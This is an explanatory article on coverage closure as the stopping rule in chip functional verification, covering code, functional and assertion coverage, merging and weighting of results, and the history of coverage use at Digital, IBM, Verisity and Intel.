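# Coverage closure as the stopping rule in chip functional verification

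## Why does chip verification need a stopping rule?

Functional verification means checking, before a chip is manufactured, whether its design meets its specification. Engineers do most of this by simulation, in which one program imitates the chip while others feed it inputs and check its outputs. No team can try every input, so each team must decide when it has tried enough. The usual criterion is coverage closure. Engineers list what the tests should exercise, use software to count how many items the tests have exercised, and stop when the tests have reached nearly everything on the list and a reviewer has excused the rest.

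### The design and its testbench

Engineers simulate the source code that describes the chip. Designers write this code in a language such as Verilog or VHDL, at a level of detail called register-transfer level, or RTL. It defines the registers, which are small memories that hold a value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, and the logic that computes each new value from the old ones. Other tools later turn the RTL into logic gates and then into the geometry of a physical chip. Intel's Pentium 4 processor, with 42 million transistors, took more than a million lines of RTL, according to Bentley's 2001 insider account, *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor*.

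Checking this code is a different job from checking the chips that come out of the factory, although engineers call both "test". The textbook chapter *Behavioral Test and Verification* distinguishes two questions about an integrated circuit (IC), or chip: "Was the IC fabricated correctly?" and "Was the IC designed correctly?" A speck of dust on the wafer can ruin one chip and leave the next one intact, so the manufacturer tests every chip and throws the bad ones away. A design error is in every copy, so sorting the chips does not help. The Indian lecture series NPTEL's *Introduction to Digital VLSI Design Flow* notes that there are many chips to test but only one design to verify. *Manufacturing Test*, a set of university lecture slides (Abraham, 2020), equates a fatal logic bug with a million defective parts per million.

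To simulate the design, engineers build a testbench, which is software that drives the design's inputs and checks its outputs. For example, the design under test might be a queue that holds up to 16 data words and returns them in order of arrival. A stimulus generator picks the operations, such as "write this word" or "read one". A driver converts them into ones and zeros on the queue's input wires, and the simulator works out tick by tick how the RTL responds. A monitor records the outputs, and a checker compares them with the right answers. For a queue, those answers can come from an ordinary software list that receives the same writes and reads, which engineers call a reference model, or golden model. The test passes if the outputs match and fails if they don't, in which case somebody has to find out why.

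A test may fail because of a bug in the testbench. Bentley's team found a significant number of bugs in its own test environments, and left them out of its total of 7,855 logic bugs filed before manufacture. A pass can mislead too, because the checker is based on someone's reading of the specification, and specifications are often incomplete. Bennett and Eder (2025) report in *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* that some in the industry regard specifications as closer to a statement of intent than to a rigorous reference. So a pass means only that the tested inputs produced no discrepancy of the kind the checker was written to detect.

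### Directed and random tests

The older way to produce stimulus is to write it by hand. In a directed test for the queue, an engineer might fill it with sixteen words, try to add a seventeenth, and check that the queue rejects it. Anyone who reads the test can see its purpose. But such tests take expert time to write, and they exercise only the situations an expert has thought of.

In constrained-random verification, an engineer declares constraints on the inputs, and a constraint solver generates inputs that satisfy them all. Some constraints rule out illegal inputs, such as a read and a reset on the same tick. Others set the proportions of different kinds of input, so that tests favour the kinds the engineer suspects are more likely to expose a bug. Each new random seed gives a new test with almost no human effort. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NOVA*, call this the most widely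 used industrial workflow for functional verification. Setting up the generator still takes work, and Bennett and Eder note that an industrial one can have over 1,000 constraints to set. They also describe a common division of labour in which a team first uses directed tests to establish basic function and look for the expected bugs, then runs automatically generated tests in volume to find bugs that arise from rare, hard-to-predict conditions. The volume stage takes most of the simulation time.

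The drawback is that nobody can tell by reading the tests what they have tested. Suppose the queue's generator issues one operation per tick and is set to read twice as often as it writes. The queue will be empty or nearly so most of the time, and full on only about one tick in 131,000. A run of 10,000 ticks would probably never fill it, so any bug in the handling of a full queue would stay hidden and the report would show only passes.

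On the Pentium 4, which relied heavily on random generators, Bentley called measuring what the tests had reached "an absolute necessity" because without it the team would have tested some areas over and over and left others untouched. Even tests that people had designed missed much of what they were meant to cover. Bentley's architecture group developed over 12,000 tests to explore everything the processor's instruction set allowed. The team found that these tests took less than 10 percent of the paths through the microcode (the internal routines that carry out a processor's more complicated operations). The test writers had arranged memory to avoid page faults and similar events, which take a long time to simulate, so the tests never ran the microcode that handles them. The team changed the tests and found several bugs there.

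### Why nobody can test everything

A verification team cannot run every case. Consider a circuit with no memory that multiplies two 64-bit numbers. Each operand can take 2^64 values, so there are 2^128 input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that checked a billion pairs per second would need about 10^22 years, while the universe is a little over 10^10 years old. Most blocks of a chip also hold internal state, and each extra bit of it can double the number of cases, so even 100 bits of registers can multiply the count by 2^100. Many bugs appear only after a particular sequence of inputs has put those registers into a particular state.

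Even a very large project can do only a small amount of work compared with numbers like these. Intel's simulation pool for the Pentium 4 grew to several thousand computers, which ran around the clock at over 90 percent of capacity. The model of the full chip ran at 3 to 5 clock cycles per second on the better machines. At 5 cycles per second, one computer would need almost nine years to simulate a single second of the finished processor's work. (Models of parts of the chip ran much faster, and the team did a lot of its testing on those.) By the time the design went to manufacture, the project had accumulated 2.384 × 10^11 simulated cycles of all kinds. Bentley compares this to roughly two minutes on a single 1 GHz processor, but the division gives 238 seconds, or about four minutes. A customer's machine would therefore run more cycles in its first few minutes of use than the whole project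 had simulated.

Random sampling is unlikely to find a bug when the failing cases are rare enough. One bug in the Pentium 4's floating-point multiplier set a rounding bit incorrectly for certain combinations of operands, and only when the processor was rounding up. Bentley puts the chance that random operands would hit the condition at about 1 in 5 × 10^20. Even if every simulated cycle in the project had been a new random multiplication in the right rounding mode, the chance of finding the bug would have been about one in two billion.

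Intel caught it by formal verification, in which a tool tries to prove mathematically that the RTL satisfies a stated property for all inputs. This solves the problem for some blocks. The Pentium 4 team maintained over 10,000 such proofs, which uncovered more than 100 bugs. Bentley believed that no other activity before manufacture would have found about 20 of them. But the team never considered proving the entire design, which was far beyond the tools of the day. According to Bennett and Eder, this is still out of reach for complex designs, because the number of states that a proof tool must reason about explodes as a design grows. A proof also covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. Simulation remains the main method, and it always tests only a sample of a design's possible behavior.

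### Tape-out and the cost of being wrong

Software teams can ship a product with incomplete testing and fix bugs later. Chip teams have much less room to do this after tape-out, the release of the finished design to manufacturing. A factory prints a chip layer by layer through photomasks, which work roughly like stencils, and each design needs its own set. *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, a mid-2022 analyst's article from SemiAnalysis, put the price of a mask set at over $1 million for 28-nanometre manufacturing technology and over $10 million for 7-nanometre, and projected that it would approach $40 million at 3-nanometre.

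If engineers find a serious error in the finished silicon, they may have to correct the design and manufacture it again, which is called a respin. A respin usually reuses part of the old mask set, so it can cost less than the first run, but SemiAnalysis estimates that new masks, a new run of wafers and packaging take a few months each time. Intel's Ice Lake server chip first powered on in December 2018, went through six revisions and launched in April 2021. Intel sells enough chips to absorb the cost of the masks, and the delay hurt it more. A few respins can put a start-up out of business if it has one product and a fixed amount of money.

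Bugs are even harder to fix after the chip is sold. *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, a 2025 blog post from Siemens, which sells verification tools, slightly overstates the difficulty when it warns companies with a software culture that hardware has no "patch later". An article on the industry site SemiWiki says a lucky team may find a software change that avoids the bug without much loss of speed or function, while an unlucky team faces a costly product update. Nobody knows at tape-out which kind of bug remains.

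Some bugs nearly always remain. A bug escape is a design error that gets past the stage that should have caught it. Abraham, crediting Intel, reports that 98 percent of functional bugs are found before tape-out and 2 percent after. At that ratio, a project with 7,855 bugs filed before tape-out, as on the Pentium 4, would have about 160 left to find afterwards. (This is an illustration; Bentley gives no such count.) The Pentium 4's first silicon worked well, but the chip still needed ten months between tape-out and approval for production, which was an Intel speed record for a new design of its type.

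Siemens's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5 percent of respondents on chip projects reported first silicon good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent two years earlier. The figure deserves some caution because the study's executive findings put the sample at 320 people on such projects, and Siemens sells verification tools. Respondents also blamed power, timing and firmware for respins, so not every respin is a failure of functional verification, and Siemens does not claim to have found the cause of the fall. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that teams know when verification is done.

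Waiting longer also has risks. Another month of simulation ties up engineers and computers that the next product needs, and it delays delivery to customers who have planned around the original date. Siemens found that verification already takes about half of project time. The team must decide when to stop without knowing which bugs remain.

### Why passing tests do not settle it

Teams can't easily tell when to stop from a long run of tests without a failure, though that is the natural signal to wait for. SemiWiki describes a saturation point in random testing after which teams find no new bugs and run more cycles only to build confidence, with no clear way to tell how many are enough.

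Elementary statistics show that a long run of passing simulations is weak evidence that a chip works. Suppose all 2.384 × 10^11 of the Pentium 4's simulated cycles had passed, each was an independent sample of the work customers would give the chip, and the checkers missed nothing. All three assumptions are far too generous. If the true chance of failure per cycle is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n cycles is (1 − p)^n, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 3/n, or 1.3 × 10^-11 here. At the processor's launch speed of 1.4 billion cycles per second, a chip with that failure rate would fail about once a minute. A simulated cycle can be much more likely to expose a bug than an ordinary one, because engineers steer their random tests towards trouble. But that depends on how well they steer, which the number of passes doesn't measure, since the queue that never filled up also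 passed all its tests.

A team wants a stopping rule, a criterion for ending testing that it sets before the deadline is close enough to influence the choice. The rule informs sign-off, the formal decision that verification is complete enough to proceed, but does not replace the people who make that decision. In *Achieving Functional Verification Closure*, Anderson insists that taping out is always a judgement call, which engineers base on thoroughness metrics, the rate and complexity of the bugs they are still finding, and their own experience.

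Coverage closure is the part of that judgement that a team can express as a number. The team draws up a coverage model, which lists everything it has decided to count, whether lines of RTL, situations from the specification or stated properties of signals. It reaches closure when tests have hit every item that reviewers have not excluded, up to an agreed threshold. Bennett and Eder add that the tests must also have shown correct behaviour at each item, a condition that is easy to overlook when coverage is charted as a number. They also state that closure does not guarantee a design free of bugs. Peng and colleagues define closure as hitting every item, but observe that in practice teams settle for an approximation and stop when coverage no longer grows or the time set aside for verification has run out.

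## What do code, functional and assertion coverage count?

Every item in a coverage model is a counter, which engineers usually call a bin. Accellera, an industry body that sets standards for chip-design tools, created the *Unified Coverage Interoperability Standard (UCIS)* (2012) so that tools from different vendors could share coverage data. The standard reduces all coverage to one pattern, in which a bin goes up by one when a certain event happens and a certain condition holds. Most coverage figures depend only on whether each bin is still at zero, so a situation that came up once counts as much as one that came up a million times.

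Code, functional and assertion coverage count events from different sources. A tool extracts the events for code coverage from the RTL, while an engineer defines those for functional coverage from the specification. Assertion coverage records whether the tests triggered the properties that engineers asked a tool to check, and whether certain sequences of events occurred. A score of 90 percent in one type of coverage therefore has no fixed relation to 90 percent in another.

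### Code coverage

Code coverage takes almost no effort to collect. Ellis and Jain point out in *Unraveling the Complexities of Functional Coverage* that users write no extra code for it and only have to switch it on in the simulator. The RTL fragment below tracks how many words are held in a smaller version of the previous section's queue, with room for 8 words instead of 16. The register `count` is 4 bits wide, and at most one of the three assignments changes it on each clock tick.

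```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)                count <= 0;
  else if (write && !read)  count <= count + 1;
  else if (read && !write)  count <= count - 1;
```

Line coverage, or statement coverage, is the share of lines that the simulator has executed at least once. A test that resets the queue, writes one word and reads it back executes all three assignments, so it reaches 100 percent in three ticks.

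Branch coverage counts the ways out of each decision. This fragment has a fourth branch with no line of its own. If `write` and `read` are both 0, or both 1, no assignment runs and `count` keeps its value. The three-tick test never took this branch, but a single idle tick would.

An idle tick and a tick with both operations take the same branch, though a bug might affect only one of them. Condition coverage (or expression coverage) separates them by recording the values of the individual inputs to a decision. In its most demanding form it has a bin for every combination of values, so `write && !read` has four, and the tests need a tick with both operations to hit them all. The last line also has four bins, but one can't be hit, because the simulator evaluates `read && !write` only when `write && !read` is false, which rules out `write` at 1 and `read` at 0. The two conditions can therefore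 score at most 7 out of 8, and somebody has to work out why and exclude the eighth bin.

Condition coverage also comes in less demanding forms. Accellera's standard defines nine ways of counting the inputs to a logical expression, using the example `a & (b | c)`, which means "a, and also b or c". One method has a bin for each of the eight combinations of inputs. Another only requires each input to have been both 0 and 1 at some point, which makes six bins. Two tests, one with all the inputs at 0 and one with all of them at 1, score 25 percent by the first method and 100 percent by the second. Those two tests would give the same results if the designer had typed `a & b & c` by mistake. Managers therefore learn very little from a report of 100 percent condition coverage unless it names the method.

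Toggle coverage records whether each bit has changed from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. The tests so far have put only one word in the queue, so three of the four bits in `count` have never changed. The top bit becomes 1 only when `count` reaches 8 (1000 in binary), so full toggle coverage requires a test to fill the queue. This is partly luck, because it depends on the queue having eight entries. With seven entries, `count` would need only three bits, and a test could toggle all of them by storing four words. Toggle coverage would then not show that the queue had never filled, unless the design also had a wire to signal "full".

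The remaining kind of code coverage applies to state machines, which are circuits that step through a fixed set of named states. This one requests the use of a shared bus, transfers some data and goes back to waiting:

```verilog
if (abort) state <= IDLE;
else case (state)
  IDLE:     if (start) state <= REQUEST;
  REQUEST:  if (grant) state <= TRANSFER;
  TRANSFER: if (done)  state <= IDLE;
endcase
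```

State coverage counts the states that the tests have entered, and transition coverage counts the transitions made between them. Suppose the tests complete several transfers, wait in every state, and abort one transfer halfway through. They execute every line, take every branch and enter all three states, but they make only three of the four possible transitions. No test aborts while the circuit is waiting for a grant, which would take it from REQUEST to IDLE. The line that causes this transition also runs when a transfer is aborted, so line coverage doesn't reveal the missing transition.

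State machines also seem harder to cover in practice. In *CovR*, Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda (2026) used language models to write testbenches for 16,514 designs, revised each testbench using its coverage report, and kept the version with the highest coverage. Median coverage was 100 percent for lines, toggles, conditions and branches, but 75 percent for state machines. Most of the designs were small, with a median of six branches, so these results are weak evidence about a whole processor. Some of the shortfall is permanent, because a design can contain signals that never change and states it can never enter.

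A hit in code coverage proves that the simulator exercised that piece of RTL with some input, but not that the result was right. If the designer had typed `count + 2` instead of `count + 1`, the same tests would produce the same line coverage, and the team would need a checker to find the mistake.

Code coverage also can't reveal a missing feature. Suppose the specification requires the queue to raise a warning when it holds six words, but the designer forgot to implement it. The tool counts only what is in the RTL, which has no line or wire for the warning, so the incomplete design can still reach 100 percent. It may get there sooner because it has less code to exercise.

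### Functional coverage

An engineer has to put the warning on a list to find out whether the tests have exercised it. SystemVerilog is an extended version of Verilog with features for testbenches, and an early Accellera draft of its coverage chapter defines functional coverage as a measure of how much of the specification, as represented by the features in the test plan, the tests have exercised. Since the list doesn't come from the RTL, it can have a bin for "warning on" even if the designer forgot to build the warning. In that case, the bin stays empty and someone looks into why.

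For the queue, an engineer might decide that the tests should try every operation at every level of occupancy. In SystemVerilog this takes a few lines:

```systemverilog
covergroup queue_use @(posedge clk);
  level:    coverpoint count { bins n[] = {[0:8]}; }  // 9 bins
  op:       coverpoint {write, read};                 // 4 bins
  level_op: cross level, op;                          // 36 bins
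endgroup
```

A coverage point, or coverpoint, is a value to monitor. At each sampling event, here a clock tick, the simulator compares the value with every bin and adds one to the count of the bin that matches, as cocotb-coverage's *Introduction* explains. The queue can hold from 0 to 8 words, so it has nine levels. In any tick it can be idle, read, written, or read and written at once, which makes four operations. The cross has one bin for each combination of level and operation, for a total of 36 (9 × 4). Verification Gentleman's *Coverage Extensibility in SystemVerilog 2023* (2026) describes a recent addition to the language that allows one covergroup to extend another, so teams can build on older coverage models.

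Suppose the specification forbids reading from the queue when it is empty and writing to it when it is full. This rules out four bins: read and read-with-write at level 0, and write and read-with-write at level 8. The engineer can mark these bins as illegal. The simulator then reports an error if a test hits one, and leaves them out of the total, which falls to 32.

Suppose the tests have hit 31 of the 32 legal bins, missing only a read and write in the same tick with seven words in the queue. Coverage is 31/32, or 96.9 percent. If the engineer had forgotten to mark the four illegal bins, the same tests would score 31/36, or 86.1 percent, and no legal test could raise the figure above 88.9 percent. Accellera's *Section 18.4.4 Excluding coverage point values or transitions*, a note by the SystemVerilog committee, states that a bin with no values left in it drops out of both the numerator and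 the denominator.

The choice between 32 and 36 depends on how the engineer reads the specification. If it required the queue to reject a write when full, as in the directed test of the previous section, then writing to a full queue would be legal and the tests would have to cover it. If reading from an empty queue were also legal, all 36 bins would count, and a team with 31 hits would have five holes, four of them involving a full or empty queue. An engineer who misread the specification could remove the riskiest cases from the list and raise the score by doing so.

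A hit on an illegal bin can reveal a design bug. *I'm Done Simulating; Now What?* (Kantrowitz and Noack, 1996) describes how Digital Equipment Corporation verified its Alpha 21164 processor. The team made a table of seven cache commands against the five possible states of a block of cached data, and marked the combinations that should never occur. One of these occurred four times, when the processor sent a command to mark a block as shared although it was already shared. The engineers investigated and found a design bug.

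Functional coverage is usually much harder to reach than code coverage. For example, suppose a test resets the 8-entry queue, writes eight words, reads eight words and waits one tick. While filling the queue, it also reads and writes in the same tick once, when the queue holds three words. This test achieves all the achievable code coverage on the RTL fragment for `count`, but it hits only 18 of the 32 legal bins (56 percent): eight writes, eight reads, one idle tick and one tick with both operations.

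The engineer could also have chosen larger bins. With three levels (empty, partly full and full), there would be eight legal combinations, and the same test would hit six of them, or 75 percent. Accellera's standard gives a similar example, in which an 8-bit number takes only the values 17 and 96 during a simulation. With a bin for every value, coverage is 2/256, or 0.8 percent. With eight bins of 32 values each, it is 2/8, or 25 percent. If the engineer doesn't define any bins, SystemVerilog creates them automatically, up to a default maximum of 64 according to ASIC World, which would give 3.1 percent here. Larger bins also lose detail, because once the simulator has counted levels 1 to 7 together, nobody can tell from the coverage data how often the queue held seven words.

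With small bins, crosses grow very quickly. Ellis and Jain warn that a tool can expand a cross into thousands or even millions of bins that the user never needed, and they advise engineers to list the combinations they care about. The Alpha team faced this growth with traps, the events that interrupt a processor's normal work. It aimed for good coverage of every trap by itself and every pair of traps close together, but did not make larger groups a goal. Ten kinds of trap would give 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. *Coverage-Oriented Verification of Banias*, Gluska's 2003 account of an Intel laptop processor, reports that the project measured 1.3 million conditions. Gluska concluded afterwards that the coverage was often too detailed, and that some of the lists were too large for the tests to cover adequately.

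A cross describes a single tick, but many bugs need a particular sequence of events over several ticks. SystemVerilog has transition bins for such sequences. For the queue, `bins refill = (8 => 7 => 8)` counts how often it goes from full to seven words and back to full on consecutive ticks. A test can hit the cross bins for "read when full" and "write with seven words" at widely separated times without ever producing this sequence. *A Practical Look @ SystemVerilog Coverage* uses the same notation for a state machine's longer paths, such as Idle to Go1 to Go2 and back to Idle. Transition coverage of the RTL would record those moves only one at a time.

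A functional coverage hit proves that the situation defined by the bin occurred but, as with code coverage, not that the design handled it correctly. *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* (Vedantam, 2026) gives an example from a more complicated queue, whose two sides run on different clocks. Vedantam's basic tests hit 33 of 36 bins (a different 36 from those above). They also drove the read signal from the wrong clock in places, so the queue made extra reads and the data came out wrong. The fault was in the testbench, not in the queue's RTL. Vedantam used that testbench for more than 50 days before adding a monitor that found the problem.

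Functional coverage also depends on the people who write it. Gluska calls it subjective and found that the Banias test plans described some conditions so loosely that engineers interpreted them differently and wrote the wrong coverage code. A situation nobody thinks of has no bin, so the total can reach 100 percent even if no test exercises it.

### Assertion coverage

An assertion is a statement about how signals should behave over time. A tool can monitor it during simulation or try to prove it. For the 8-entry queue, an engineer might write:

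```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
  (count == 8 && read) |=> (count == 7));
```

This means that if the queue is full and another circuit reads a word, the queue must hold seven words on the next tick. Engineers call the part before the arrow the antecedent and the part after it the consequent. (Writing to a full queue is illegal here, so a read always leaves seven.)

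If this assertion has not failed after a night of simulation, the queue may have filled up many times, with the correct count after every read. It is also possible that the queue never filled up, so the simulator never evaluated the consequent. Engineers call this second case a vacuous pass. A similar assertion would never fail under the random generator in the previous section, because that generator almost never filled its queue.

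Assertion coverage distinguishes assertions that held when checked from those that were never checked. In Accellera's standard, an assertion counts as covered only if its antecedent became true and the tool then evaluated the consequent. A team therefore needs to know how many times each assertion failed and how many times the tool evaluated its consequent. Zero failures in 40,000 such checks is evidence about the design, but an assertion with no failures because it was never checked is a coverage hole.

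On the Alpha 21164, assertion checkers found 34 percent of the bugs, more than any other method, and cache-consistency checkers found another 9 percent. Kantrowitz and Noack note that these checkers can detect a problem only after a test has created the condition they look for.

Proofs can be vacuous too. Formal tools let engineers state assumptions about the inputs, and the tool ignores all behavior that breaks them. If someone carelessly assumes that no circuit writes to the queue once it holds seven words, the tool can prove the assertion above without considering a full queue. Accellera's format for coverage data can record whether a proof was vacuous, along with the assumptions and restrictions behind it.

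Engineers can also ask the simulator to look for a sequence without judging it. They do this with a cover property, which uses the same language as an assertion:

```systemverilog
cover property (@(posedge clk)
  (count == 0 && write) ##1 read);
```

This cover property counts how often a write to an empty queue is followed by a read on the next tick (`##1` means "one tick later"). The case is worth testing because the queue must deliver a word that has only just arrived. A cover property doesn't pass or fail. KU Leuven's *Functional coverage*, a set of course notes, treats covergroups as data-oriented functional coverage and assertions as control-oriented functional coverage. So teams may put the same cover property under different headings in their reports.

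The Alpha team searched recorded signals for sequences after each simulation. It wanted to know whether its tests varied the delay before the rest of the system acknowledged a command. It found no delay of one clock tick, so it changed the settings of its random generator to produce one.

A hit on an assertion proves more than a hit in code or functional coverage. It shows that the situation arose and that the tool checked the design's behavior in it, so if the assertion didn't fail, the design met its requirement on that occasion. But the assertion above checks only the number of words, so a queue that delivered the wrong word every time could still satisfy it.

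### Merging runs and forming a total

One simulation covers little, so teams combine the results of thousands. The basic rule is a union, meaning a bin counts as hit if any run hit it. In *Merging the coverage will overwrite the covergroup reports?*, on a Cadence user forum, akagamisg asked what would happen when two runs with 60 and 80 percent coverage were merged, and was told that merging takes the union of their hits. The merged figure can be anywhere from 80 percent, if the second run hit everything the first did, to 100 percent, if each run hit every bin the other missed.

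Accellera's standard distinguishes between merging repeated runs of the same design, results from different parts of a design, and results from different methods such as simulation and formal proof. It does not fully specify the algorithm for any of these, but it defines records for the history of the data, including each test's random seed, date and pass or fail status. A team can therefore trace a result to the run that produced it and leave out failed runs. Accellera's *Download UCIS (Unified Coverage Interoperability Standard)* page still lists the 2012 version as the current release.

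Because a hit bin stays hit, coverage can be misleading after the design changes. Suppose a test filled the queue in March and a designer rewrote the counter in April. The March hit doesn't show how the new counter behaves when the queue is full, but the bin will still count as hit if the team merges the old data with the new. Accellera's standard permits tools to reject such a merge or prompt the user for more information. If the merge goes ahead, the user has to judge how meaningful the result is.

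Merging coverage from copies of the same block can also hide holes. Ellis and Jain describe a covergroup with two bins and two instances, each of which hits a different bin and so has 50 percent coverage. SystemVerilog averages the instances by default, which gives 50 percent for the pair, while a union gives 100 percent. Ellis and Jain generally recommend the union because it leaves less data to store and process. But if a chip contains two copies of the queue, and tests fill only one and empty only the other, the union will show both full and empty as covered, even though neither copy has been tested in both states and the circuits around them may differ.

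Combining coverage from simulation and proof raises a similar problem. Siemens' *How to avoid the pitfalls of mixing formal and simulation coverage* warns that the two measure different things, so simply merging them can make a team overestimate its progress. Accellera's standard says tools should not merge such data automatically.

After merging, the team has many bins, each either hit or not. Tools normally combine them into one percentage by taking a weighted average. If an item has coverage c and weight w, the total is the sum of w × c over all items, divided by the sum of the weights. All weights are equal by default. ASIC World's *Measuring Coverage* describes the same method in Vera, an earlier verification language.

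Equal weights can inflate the coverage score. The queue's covergroup contains three items: the nine levels, the four operations and the cross of the two. When the tests have hit 31 of the 32 legal combinations, they must have hit every level and every operation, so the items score 100, 100 and 96.9 percent, and the average is 99.0. The weaker test from earlier, with 18 of 32 combinations, averages 85 percent although it missed nearly half of the cross. The levels and operations are there only to build the cross, so they shouldn't count toward the total. An example in the Verification Academy forum thread *Weight of covergroup if it specify the cross* gives such coverage points a weight of zero. The queue's total then falls to 96.9 percent in the first case and 56 percent in the second.

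A team can also adjust the minimum number of hits a bin needs to count as covered, and can raise it for a rare case it worries about. In a report shown in lecture slides by Tumbush and Spear (2011), the required minimum is 1, so the tool marks a bin with 19 hits as covered.

Even a sensible average doesn't show which bins are missing. If the tests have hit 25 of the queue's 32 legal bins, coverage is 78 percent. The tests may never have left the queue idle at seven of its levels, which may not matter much. Or they might never have put a seventh word into it, which would miss four bins at level 7, two at level 8, and the write that leads from six words to seven. Gluska made the same complaint about Banias, where a figure such as 80 percent could be satisfactory or unacceptable depending on how the hits were distributed.

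Intel's answer was a more elaborate grade. For each coverage monitor, which is a group of related conditions, engineers set a weight W, a target percentage P and a target number E of covered elements that would give a good spread. If the tests reached a percentage p and covered e of those elements, the grade for a set of monitors was

G = 100 × Σ W · (e/E) · (min(p, P)/P) / Σ W.

Because of the minimum, exceeding the target percentage did not raise the grade. A monitor that reached 60 percent against a target of 80, and covered three of the four elements needed for a good spread, would score 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 out of 100. Intel then averaged the grades up through the levels of the design and tracked them every week. The grade contains more information than a plain percentage, but it also depends on more decisions, since someone at Intel had to choose every weight and target.

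### What a hole or a full score can reveal

| Family | Who or what defines the items | What a hole can reveal | What a full score cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | The tool, from the RTL | Lines, branches, input combinations, signal changes or state transitions that no test exercised, and code that no test can reach | Features missing from the RTL; wrong results that no checker caught |
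| Functional coverage | Engineers, from the specification and test plan | Listed situations that the tests never produced, including features that nobody built | Situations that nobody listed; wrong results that no checker caught |
| Assertion coverage | Engineers, as assertions and cover properties | Checks that never ran and sequences that never happened | Errors that no assertion describes; mistakes in the assertions themselves |

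## How did coverage become the definition of "verified enough"?

Chip teams used to regard a large stock of old tests as an asset. Intel's processor teams, up through the Pentium Pro, relied on a suite inherited from earlier projects. Bentley reports that these "ancestral" tests had little or no documentation and that nobody knew what they covered. Many turned out to be checks for particular bugs in older chips. The Pentium 4 team wrote more than 12,000 new tests to replace them, and ran the old suite late in the project as a cross-check. It found nothing of consequence. By then the new tests had already exposed many bugs, so this doesn't prove that the old ones had always been useless. But a team that measured progress by the number of tests would have counted all the old ones without knowing what they covered.

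### Random testing at Digital

Random generators made the number of tests even less informative, because they can produce as many as anyone wants. Digital had been using such generators for more than seven years when Kantrowitz and Noack described the Alpha 21164 in 1996. The team had six, one for the whole processor and five for particular sections. Random tests don't come with expected results, so the team checked them with a reference model and assertion checkers. It then had to find out what the tests were doing, which Kantrowitz and Noack call "the next major issue".

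The engineers recorded what happened in each simulation in a database. One of their example tables counts how often the generators randomly chose each combination of cache block size (32 or 64 bytes) and ratio of the processor's clock speed to that of the surrounding system (from 3 to 15). Every ratio came up more than 13,000 times with 64-byte blocks, but with 32-byte blocks, four ratios never came up and another came up only twice. An engineer who saw such a table would look for the fault in the scripts that picked the settings. When the team changed its scripts to reach untried cases, it usually found more bugs.

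The team at Digital used coverage mainly to find weak spots in its tests and decide what to test next, because it assumed that untested logic often contains bugs. Kantrowitz and Noack give no overall coverage percentage or threshold for tape-out, and they acknowledge that several minor bugs escaped to the first prototypes.

Engineers in manufacturing test use fault simulation to estimate what percentage of possible physical defects a set of tests would detect. The team decided against using this measure for design verification because fault simulation takes a lot of computing and its usual model of a defect, a wire stuck at 0 or 1, doesn't resemble a design bug.

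### General tools from IBM and Verisity

Digital's engineers built much of their analysis around particular parts of one processor. In *User Defined Coverage* (1998), Grinwald, Harel and colleagues at IBM presented a method that let users define what to count. Two of them, Shmuel Ur and Avi Ziv, were also among the inventors on an IBM patent that describes such a method in detail. IBM first applied for it in April 1998 and received the US patent in March 2002.

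In *Coverage measurement tool for user defined coverage models*, inventors Malka, Gluska and colleagues separate the list of items from the software that counts them. They observe that existing tools collected data and produced reports in similar ways, and differed mainly in their built-in lists. Their tool let engineers write a new list for any part of a design that worried them without writing a new tool.

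One of their examples concerns interrupts, which make a processor break off its work to deal with something else. Processors often have bugs in the way they clean up afterwards, so the engineers wanted to test every pair of instructions with every type of interrupt between them. They built the list in four steps:

1. They chose three attributes to record: the first instruction, the second instruction and the type of interrupt.
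2. They listed every combination of values. Using individual instructions would have made the list too long, so they put similar instructions into groups.
3. They wrote a database query to find these combinations in the simulation records. The second instruction had to come within six instructions of the first, with the interrupt in between.
4. They removed the combinations that the rules of the model made illegal.

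The grouping in the second step makes the definition of thoroughness depend partly on the resources available. Malka and colleagues advise users to keep a list small enough to cover with the time and computers they have, and suggest coarser lists for those who can do only "quick and dirty" testing. A score of 100 percent could therefore come from a long campaign against a detailed list or a short one against a coarse list.

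The patent also includes a comparison in which IBM ran 500,000 tests against five coverage models of processor pipelines, with 9,810 items in all. An algorithm then selected 742 tests that covered everything the full set had. By this measure, more than 99.8 percent of the tests were redundant. The redundant tests may still have been useful, since a test that repeats a listed item can trigger a bug that isn't on the list. IBM wanted the small set for quick checks after design changes.

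Malka and colleagues also proposed charting coverage over time to show when testing had stopped reaching new items. The chart would give a team a reason to change its tests or, if it was satisfied with the list, to stop testing.

Verisity, which made the testbench tool Specman, connected coverage measurement to the test generator. Its patent *System and method for measuring temporal coverage detection* (Hollander, Plotnikov and Kashai, 2004), filed in June 1999, describes a "coverage group" of items to sample, an event that triggers the sampling, and "buckets" that count the values. These closely resemble SystemVerilog's covergroups, sampling events and bins. One claim covers calculating a coverage grade and then adjusting the simulation's constraints according to that grade. A team could repeat this cycle until the grade was high enough, using coverage as a target as well as a measurement.

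The term "coverage-driven" was already in use. *A Study in Coverage-Driven Test Generation* (Benjamin et al., 1999) used coverage of a formal model, a mathematical description of a processor's behavior, to specify tests for that processor. The tests improved transition coverage by about 50 percent over existing methods and used less than a third as many instructions. The efficiency gain was large, but the researchers measured it in coverage, so it doesn't establish that the tests would also find more bugs.

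### How Intel judged the Pentium 4

Intel finished most of the Pentium 4's RTL by the middle of 1998 and taped out in December 1999. The team spent much of the time in between on verification, bug fixes and changes to make the chip faster. It wrote and reviewed an extensive list of tape-out criteria more than a year in advance. Bentley says the team had learned from experience not to leave this until just before tape-out. By then it would have been tempting to choose criteria that the design already met.

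The team used cycles run, coverage gained and bugs found together as a first-order gauge of the design's health and readiness for tape-out. Each is hard to interpret alone. By the end, the team was simulating 5 to 6 billion cycles a week, but a cycle count doesn't measure how much of the simulation is new. The number of bugs found before tape-out had risen by 350 percent since the Pentium Pro, which could mean that the new design had more bugs, that the team was better at finding them, or both. If a week of simulation produces no new bugs, coverage helps to show whether the tests reached many new situations, which is encouraging, or repeated old ones.

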